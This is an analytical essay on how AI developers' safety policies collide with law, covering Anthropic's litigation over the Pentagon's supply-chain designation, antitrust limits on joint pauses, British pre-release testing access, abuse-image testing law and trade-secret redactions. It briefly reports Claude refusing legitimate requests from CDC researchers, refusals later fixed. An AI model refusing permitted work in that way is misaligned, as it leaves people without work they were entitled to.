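To prove unconstitutional retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have defeated the claim by showing that it would have done the same without the speech, but Lin found that it had not shown this. She cited both Michael's complaints about the press and a post in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". She also held that the government had violated due process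 by branding Anthropic a security risk without notice or a chance to reply. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit considered only the FASCSA designation. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority asked whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority held that FASCSA does not require malice, so a supplier can be a risk simply because its model might refuse to work during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA requires the same malicious intent as section 3252.

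According to Steptoe, the majority relied partly on two incidents. In one, Claude refused requests from researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic claimed that its terms prohibited an operation the department might carry out. Lin described what appear to be the same incidents more mildly. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the general commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the refusals. In the military case, an unnamed executive questioned a use of Claude but did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

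Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the majority for counting refusals that Anthropic had already resolved. According to Mondaq, the majority also found that the department had skipped procedures FASCSA requires before an exclusion, but treated this as harmless error.

The courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Timing cannot settle the point, because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same statement. Michael's memo does not settle it either, since it cites both the terms and the publicity. But refusing a military contract term does not explain why the president's order extended to the federal housing regulator, or why Hegseth told contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's finding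 of retaliation is most convincing for those broader measures, which the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing. The refusal alone could more easily explain excluding Anthropic from the department's own supply chain.

On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

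As of December 2026, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider bans, but the FASCSA exclusion remains in force. Mondaq advises that contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from the department's work only if a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

### Contract terms and legal commands

A contract term binds a company only if the company agrees to it, while a law or court order binds it regardless. The clause permitting "all lawful uses" was a contract term, and Hegseth's January memo required his own officials to seek it but did not require Anthropic to accept it. Anthropic could therefore refuse without breaking any law, so its policy did not directly conflict with an external rule.

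Even some of the department's supporters agree that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer (2026) accepted this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, which criticised Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute.

The Defense Production Act could have made the request binding, because it allows the president to make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Anthropic might still have had grounds to refuse, since the Act's regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. It is unclear whether a limit on military use would count as such a term. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act.

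Whether the government may punish a company for refusing is a separate question. Its possible responses range from buying from another supplier to trying to drive away the company's other customers.

| Government response | Result in this dispute |
|---|---|
| Stop buying from the company | Lawful if the department follows procurement rules and the Constitution |
| Exclude it from the department's supply chain under FASCSA | Upheld; request for rehearing pending |
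| Exclude it from national security systems under section 3252 | Struck down |
| Bar military contractors from all business with it | Struck down; the government conceded that no statute authorised this |
| Ban its products across the federal government | Lin ruled against the agencies that had carried it out |
| Compel it to supply the model | Threatened but not attempted |

Losing the 2025 agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Even a company that doesn't sell to the military could be vulnerable to the same pressure if its customers do.

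The D.C. Circuit's decision makes refusal riskier even without the broader bans. The department can now exclude a company from subcontracts as well as direct contracts, on the ground that its restrictions make its product unreliable. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests that agencies could use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with operational requirements. Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic makes a similar argument for a rehearing, warning that companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

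A company can therefore lawfully refuse a term and still lose all its work for the department. It should estimate that loss, including sales through contractors, before it refuses.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The department's main argument is about democratic control. Voters elect the president, Congress makes the laws on surveillance and weapons, and the military answers to both. A supplier that forbids a lawful use adds its own rule, which no voter approved. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the future of the armed forces. Thayer adds the practical concern that the military cannot plan with confidence if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

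Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, but he defended the two limits. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The reliability argument gives a company the stronger reason to refuse, because a developer knows a good deal about how its own model fails. The department can run its own tests and disagree, but it should not expect a developer to endorse a use for which the developer thinks the model is unfit. The surveillance argument is a case for changing the law, which is Congress's job. A company may still decline in the meantime, since the government remains free to use another supplier.

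That last point depends on the government having another supplier. Hegseth said the department had many to choose from, which undercuts his claim that Anthropic was seizing a veto. If only one company could provide an essential capability, its refusal would restrict what an elected government could do, and Congress would have a better reason to pass a law requiring the company to supply it.

Anthropic's position would also be weaker if it expected to approve individual operations. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Either way, a commander cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, so a supplier willing to allow exceptions should write them into the contract in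 advance.

Outside lawyers and officials disagreed too. The *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. Lin ruled more narrowly, based on what Anthropic had said about its limits. If courts accepted the brief's argument, companies could use it against many safety laws, because a law that requires a safeguard also interferes with a design choice.

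Seventeen former national security officials supported a rehearing in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they argued Hegseth announced the decision first and supplied the reasons later. They also warned that companies would avoid adopting safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation. Foretek's (2026) *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* reports that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose.

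### What OpenAI and others accepted

Within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. The agreement allegedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was writing about a rival on the day the government announced its measures against Anthropic, so his description is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to.

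A contractual limit can forbid a use that software would not recognise. For example, a request to match names against addresses may contain no sign that the results will feed a mass surveillance programme. But the supplier has to trust the customer to comply. A technical safeguard can block some requests without the customer's cooperation, although it will miss others and may block legitimate work.

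A reader comparing military agreements should therefore check whether the contract prohibits a use outright or only requires it to be lawful. If it only requires lawfulness, it limits surveillance no more than existing law does, which was Amodei's objection. The reader should also check who can change the technical safeguards, because a safeguard that the department can order the supplier to remove gives little lasting protection.

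Hegseth claimed that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but employees at OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Trade associations for technology companies, whose members faced sudden uncertainty about products that contained Claude, also filed in support of Anthropic.

### Instructions to withhold or change a model

A government may also want a developer to hold back a model. This seldom conflicts with a frontier safety policy, because such policies set conditions for release and do not usually promise to release anything. The company can comply even if the request is informal. It should still ask for the legal basis and record whether it is obeying an order or making its own choice. Otherwise, outsiders cannot judge claims such as ARI's that officials have regularly prevented releases on unspecified criteria.

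Whether an instruction to change a model conflicts with the company's policy depends on the change. The company can normally add a safeguard without breaking its policy. It may also be able to remove one if the policy allows exceptions for vetted users, such as disease researchers whose legitimate questions a general-purpose model refuses. If the policy allows no exception, the company has to determine whether the instruction is a legitimate command and, if it is, work through the responses described earlier.

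How quickly a change takes effect also matters. Anthropic could not alter the copies of Claude the department had already installed, so it would have had to train a replacement, which the department would then have tested. A demand for a different model can therefore leave time to go to court, whereas an agreement to drop a contractual limit takes effect as soon as both sides sign it.

### Handling a demand

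A company should get the demand in writing. Hegseth delivered his ultimatum orally. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) recorded that it received a notice on 4 March but did not receive the written determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. Its head of policy had attended the meeting and later gave the court an account that the government did not dispute. Anyone in the same position should write a dated note that day and send the official a message such as this:

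> At today's meeting you asked us to remove two limits on the use of our model by 5 p.m. on Friday. Please confirm the request in writing and tell us which law or contract clause you are relying on, what will happen if we decline, and how we can appeal. We will continue to provide the service on its current terms while we discuss the request.

The legal authority behind a demand determines where and how a company can object. Anthropic had to challenge the section 3252 designation in a district court and the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit. If it had challenged only one, the other would have stayed in force even after a complete win. A company's lawyers should compare each statute's definitions and required steps with what the officials did, and note the deadline for any appeal.

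To tell a contract term from a legal command, the company can ask what law it would break by refusing. If there is none, it is free to decline and should prepare to lose the contract. If officials cite a statute, the company should check that the statute covers this demand and this company. A threat to use a legal power is not yet an order, so Anthropic did not have to act as though the Defense Production Act already applied.

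During the dispute, the company should keep its safeguards in place and keep providing the service it promised. Anthropic kept its two limits and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Suddenly cutting off service could have endangered people who depended on it, and would have supported Michael's claim that the company might interfere with operations. If a model wrongly refuses legitimate requests, the company should fix the problem quickly and ask the customer to confirm the fix in writing. Resolved complaints can still be used as evidence, as old refusals were in the D.C. Circuit.

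The company should also explain publicly which uses it excludes and why, and describe the demand in general terms. It can usually do this without revealing classified operations or confidential contract language. Amodei's statement of 26 February did much of this. Speaking out is risky, since Michael treated Anthropic's publicity as a sign of hostility, but it was also the basis of the retaliation claim that Anthropic won in California.

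Executives should take the same care with internal messages. In the leaked memo, Amodei described much of what OpenAI and the department had said as "just straight up lies". In court, the government cited a news article about the memo as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin noted that the article was dated the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and that nothing suggested he had known of the memo when he decided.

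## When the law restricts what the policy requires

A law written for another purpose can prohibit a safety measure that a company wants to take. Competition law may stop rival developers from agreeing to slow development, and laws against child sexual abuse images can make it a crime to test whether a model produces such images. In September 2026 the US administration kept two American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, although it may never have issued a legal order.

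### Joint slowdowns and competition law

An agreement among rivals to slow down together would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, but it could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrict trade. The law protects customers, who usually benefit when companies compete to offer better products sooner.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", which means they refuse to hear any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually in this group. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause the same way, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

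Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages it caused, so its lawyers may advise against taking the risk.

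The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme.

| Arrangement | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
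| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High, with a risk of per se illegality |

Features that would make a pause reliable, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

A public offer to pause if others do carries some risk too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to signal to its main rival how the two could end a price war. Companies are safer asking for a law that would slow all of them, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint lobbying.

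### Why sharing test results is easier to defend

Suppose company A discovers a type of prompt that defeats its bioweapon filter and sends the details to company B. B finds the same weakness in its own model and delays release by two weeks to fix it. The exchange makes both products safer, and B alone decided to delay. If the two had instead agreed that neither would release a model until both had fixed the problem, they would have jointly limited what customers could buy.

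In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques, but not for discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development. A company should therefore remove its commercial plans from a test report before sending it to a rival.

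Setting joint safety standards requires more care than sharing test results. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can reach the market. Letting smaller developers take part and publishing the technical reasons for a threshold would reduce that concern.

### The response to Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, such as limits on the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. He wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging, and will require government support", and a footnote mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. His proposal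 for embedded evaluators did not require an agreement between rivals.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, according to a fuller version of the same story (Huamani, 2026).

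Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough alone. But three days before the suit, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs will want to know what the companies discussed.

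Federal antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow companies to coordinate on safety. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that his department was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI.

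These comments are consistent with Felstead, because neither official said that rivals could lawfully agree to slow down. Altman and Lehane also said that OpenAI needed no exemption, but Lehane was referring to safety talks and Altman to giving the public confidence in safety. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, but his objection is a good reason to keep any waiver narrow and to include smaller companies in the talks.

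A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Companies cannot rely on the exemption unless Congress enacts it, and even then a right to share information would not authorise a joint pause.

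### Three routes to lawful coordination

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter by describing what it plans to do. The department then says whether it currently intends to sue. In 2014 it gave CyberPoint, a security company, a favourable letter about a platform for sharing information about cyber threats. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Neither prevents private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, so a letter would not have blocked the subscribers' lawsuit, although a court might find the letter's reasoning persuasive.

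A statutory exemption gives more protection because courts have to apply it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the participants notify the government. But it excludes most agreements that restrict the participants' other research. Two companies could therefore use it for a joint safety laboratory but not for a promise to stop training larger models.

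The government can also lead the agreement. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies when conditions may directly threaten national defence. Officials chair the meetings that develop an agreement, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve its purpose. Companies have a defence against antitrust claims for actions taken under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

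An agreement to slow AI development would need an administration that believed the danger was real. Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by requiring a pause, because, as Felstead notes, companies obeying a legal mandate are not conspiring with one another. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have that advantage, but they would suit an imminent danger better than the gradual slowdown Amodei proposed.

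### Early access for Britain's institute

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, when the developer can still fix a problem or delay the model.

The institute first lost access on 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting it test the model beforehand. This had not happened with an Anthropic model before. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

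On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute's test of Astra makes that claim doubtful.

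The legal basis is unclear. ITPro and Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describe a request and mention no statute, while NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, describes a policy that required White House approval. The government could have used export controls, which are binding. It had placed them on two earlier Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them around the end of June, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unless the government issued a similar order in September, the companies could have refused without breaking the law, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave them reason to fear the consequences.

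They apparently did not object. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, attributes this to Politico. It also says that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1 after the request, but Anthropic had released that model three weeks before the launches that prompted the request. Either officials had made an earlier request or Anthropic had its own reasons for restricting access.

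The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The request served a reasonable purpose if US officials wanted to find security risks in a model before foreign governments saw it. As reported, it determined who tested first but left the release dates to the companies. They could have let US officials finish, given the institute its turn, and then released the models. If each government needed two weeks, the second test would have delayed release by two weeks.

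Besides getting the request in writing, the company should ask for an end date and propose that the two governments test together. If it decides to release the model without the foreign test, it should disclose that and arrange the test as soon as possible after release. Testing then can still lead to better safeguards for customers, though it comes too late to inform the release decision.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

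A developer that promises to keep its model from producing child sexual abuse images needs to know whether its safeguards work. The most direct test is to ask the model for such images and count how many it produces. But making or possessing them is a crime even if no real child posed for them. The law protects children whose photographs someone could alter and prevents trade in material abusers use to groom victims.

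Under English law, it is an offence to make an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, a category that includes realistic computer-generated images. The Protection of Children Act 1978 has a defence for people who need to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer whose tests produced such images could argue that the tests prevent crime, but it would have to prove this in court, after its staff had risked prosecution.

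In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to let approved testers do this work lawfully. Ministers would authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Before testing, a developer should confirm that the provisions are in force and that its authorisation covers the staff, contractors and computers it will use. British authorisation does not protect a developer under American law if the test runs on a server in the United States.

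The main US statutes have no comparable exception for safety testing. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on images made without real children. Congress responded the next year with one provision covering computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child and another covering obscene drawings and other depictions. A company therefore can't assume that an image is legal just because a model invented the child.

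Federal law gives people charged with possession a defence if they had fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That may help an employee who comes across an image by accident, but it is too narrow for systematic testing. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure. If the model failed 2% of the time, 300 attempts would produce about six illegal images.

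American developers can still test parts of the system lawfully. They can disconnect the image generator and check whether the filter blocks prohibited requests. They can also test separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. Removing sexual content from the training data reduces that risk. None of these methods measures how often the complete system would let illegal images through, so a company that uses them should not claim to have measured this directly.

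### Choosing between permission, exemption and public testing

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission in advance | Officials can review a specific plan and attach conditions | A permission protects only against those it binds |
| Exemption by statute | Courts must apply it | It takes time to pass, and broad wording can protect harmful conduct |
| A public body does the work | Companies need not coordinate or handle illegal material | It depends on the body's expertise and the government's priorities |

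A business review letter is probably enough for sharing test results, because that conduct is already easy to defend. A joint slowdown needs a statute or a government-led agreement, because a letter would not protect the companies from private lawsuits. Congress should limit any exemption to named safety measures and give it an end date, so that companies cannot use it to protect their market position.

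Testing models for abuse images requires both permission and a legal exemption, as in Britain. A general exemption for "research" would give offenders a defence they could misuse, while a prosecutor's informal assurance might not hold under the next prosecutor. Having a public body run the tests would reduce the number of people who handle the images, but developers would still need results quickly enough to fix a model before release.

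Having government bodies test for other risks avoids some legal problems but makes developers dependent on government. The British institute had expertise and long-standing arrangements with developers, yet it lost access when the White House objected. A developer that relies on one government tester should have another evaluator ready.

### When "the law prevents us" is an excuse

A company has a good legal reason to omit a safety measure if a binding rule bars that exact measure and the company has done whatever the rule still allows. Outsiders can ask the company to name the rule, say when it sought permission, and describe what it did instead.

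Competition law does not stop a company from slowing down alone. Anthropic needed no agreement with anyone to postpone its next training run. If a company claims antitrust law prevents it from delaying a model, it probably means it fears losing ground to rivals. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That pressure is a serious problem, but a company should describe it as a commercial one.

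A company's efforts to obtain permission are also evidence. In mid-September, Woodward said that no frontier developer had asked his office for a meeting, even though industry leaders were publicly calling for an exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. This weakens the charge that they never tried to get permission. But a request for a business review letter would be better evidence that they had a workable safety plan, because they would have to describe the plan in detail and the department normally publishes the request with its reply.

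It is harder to judge a claim that rests on a private conversation with officials. The company can make it easier by publishing a short account such as this one, in which the dates are invented:

> We did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to this model before release. On 10 March a White House office asked us to wait until US officials had tested it. The office cited no law, and we chose to agree. US testing ended on 18 March. We released the model on 20 March and gave the institute access on 23 March.

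This shows that the company never faced a legal bar. It chose to accept the request and, after US testing ended, to release the model without waiting for the institute.

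## Redacting trade secrets from required disclosures

Laws that require a company to publish safety documents usually let it remove sensitive details first. A developer might remove the wording of a prompt that defeats its bioweapon filter, because attackers could copy it. But it could also lawfully remove the filter's failure rate, and then readers couldn't judge how dangerous the model is.

### What the law lets a company remove

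SB 53 lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act closely follows these rules, but a company should compare the wording before reusing a California redaction in New York.

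Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. The European AI Office still receives the full documents, subject to the Code's national security exception.

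| | SB 53, and the RAISE Act in similar terms | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
| Description and justification | Required, as far as secrecy permits | No itemised explanation to the public |
| Keeping the full text | Five years | The AI Office receives the full reports; signatories keep technical documentation for at least ten years |
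| Who may see it | No automatic access for officials; the attorney general can seek it in an investigation | The AI Office, which must protect trade secrets |
| Who can challenge a redaction | The attorney general, by suing; no special procedure | The AI Office, through its enforcement powers |

A company should check Illinois's SB 315 separately on all five points. A 2025 Illinois bill would have let the attorney general request the full text and would have required a yearly outside audit, but the enacted law may not have kept those terms.

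The public may learn more from a Californian framework than from a European summary, because California starts from the full document and lets companies redact it. But a fact that a company redacts in California may reach nobody outside the company, whereas the European regulator will normally have it. EU residents can also ask the Commission for documents it holds. It may withhold them to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and applicants can challenge a refusal in court.

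SB 53's redaction clause applies to documents that a developer publishes. It doesn't mention the incident reports that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, so a company cannot rely on it to redact those reports.

### What counts as a trade secret

Information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. California and federal law both use this test, with small differences. Companies do not register trade secrets, so in many cases nobody decides whether information qualifies until someone disputes it in court.

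Trade secrets can include much of what an AI company knows. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists model architecture, training data, computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability can qualify if the company guards it and rivals would benefit from knowing.

Some of these facts are also what an outsider needs to judge a model's risks.

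| Fact | Use to a rival | Use to someone judging risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Suggests how efficient the company's methods are | Shows how far the model goes beyond earlier ones |
| Safeguard failure rate | Shows which defences work, if the company gives details | Shows how often dangerous requests succeed |
| Scores of an unreleased model | Shows what is achievable | Shows how close the company is to a threshold |
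| Testing method | Saves the cost of inventing one | Shows whether the results deserve trust |

Training compute meets the legal test for a trade secret fairly easily. A rival that knows both a model's score and the compute used to train it can estimate how much the company gains from better methods. Being covered by SB 53 already reveals that a developer's training compute has reached 10²⁶ operations, or will by the time training finishes, but the actual figure could be many times higher.

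An overall failure rate has a weaker claim to trade secret protection. Knowing that a filter misses 2% of dangerous requests does not show a rival how to build a better one. The company may lose customers over the flaw, but that loss would not come from a rival copying its work. A detailed breakdown of the failures has a better claim because it could save a rival months of testing.

### How the exception can hollow out disclosure

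Hattingh wrote about four state bills in September 2025, two weeks before California enacted SB 53. He accepted that companies need some protection, but argued that the bills would let them withhold trade secrets even when the public needed the information to understand a catastrophic risk.

In his example, a developer invents a highly efficient safety test. If competitors could copy the test once they knew its basic idea, the developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply. The public would know that the developer had tested its model, but not whether the test was any good.

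Companies also have a reason to make trade secret claims that would fail in court. A company can redact an embarrassing fact that is arguably a trade secret and wait to see whether anyone objects. The bills required companies to describe and justify their redactions but, as Hattingh points out, set no standard for an adequate justification.

Both criticisms still apply to SB 53 as enacted, which has no exception for facts that the public needs and no procedure for reviewing redactions. The law does limit redactions to what is "necessary", so the attorney general could argue that a company that removed more has failed to publish its framework as required. But an excessive redaction is hard to suspect without having seen the full text.

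Under Hattingh's proposal, a company could not withhold as a trade secret any information the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. It could still withhold the information on another ground, such as public safety. The company would also have to send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the company's case and its suggestions for other ways to disclose. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

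Those changes would improve SB 53, but a company has freedom over what goes into its framework, so it could leave a fact out from the start and have no redaction to describe or justify. A stricter rule on redactions might even encourage this. To prevent it, legislators would have to list the facts that a framework or report must include, such as the failure rate of each safeguard the company relies on.

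### The case for secrecy

Security is the best reason to keep some details from the public. A description of how testers defeated a filter would help anyone else who wants to defeat it, and a plan of the defences around a model's weights would help a thief. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a company can release withheld details later.

Commercial secrecy also benefits the public, because a company has less reason to pay for research, whether on safety or capabilities, if rivals can use the results for free. If a company expects to publish everything its staff write down, its lawyers may encourage them to write less, which would leave regulators and outside evaluators with fewer records to review.

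Another argument for redaction in frontier AI is that disclosing commercial secrets can be dangerous. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after Anthropic had removed much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster."

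This is a good reason to hide a method but a much weaker reason to hide the result, since a rival cannot copy a research technique from the statement that progress has doubled. Anthropic did let METR publish its overall conclusions. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders cannot tell from the published document which ones safety alone would have justified.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

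Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, with no exception that lets them redact trade secrets. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how it cleaned them. The law exempts some systems entirely, such as those built for national security and available only to federal bodies.

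xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general in federal court at the end of December 2025. It made three constitutional claims:

- The law takes private property without compensation, because publishing details of its datasets would destroy their value as trade secrets.
- The law compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment.
- The law is too vague, because a developer cannot tell how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

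In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. He accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its datasets too generally to show that it had trade secrets the law would expose. He was also not persuaded that xAI would probably win on its other claims. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and an appeal or later judgment may have changed the result.

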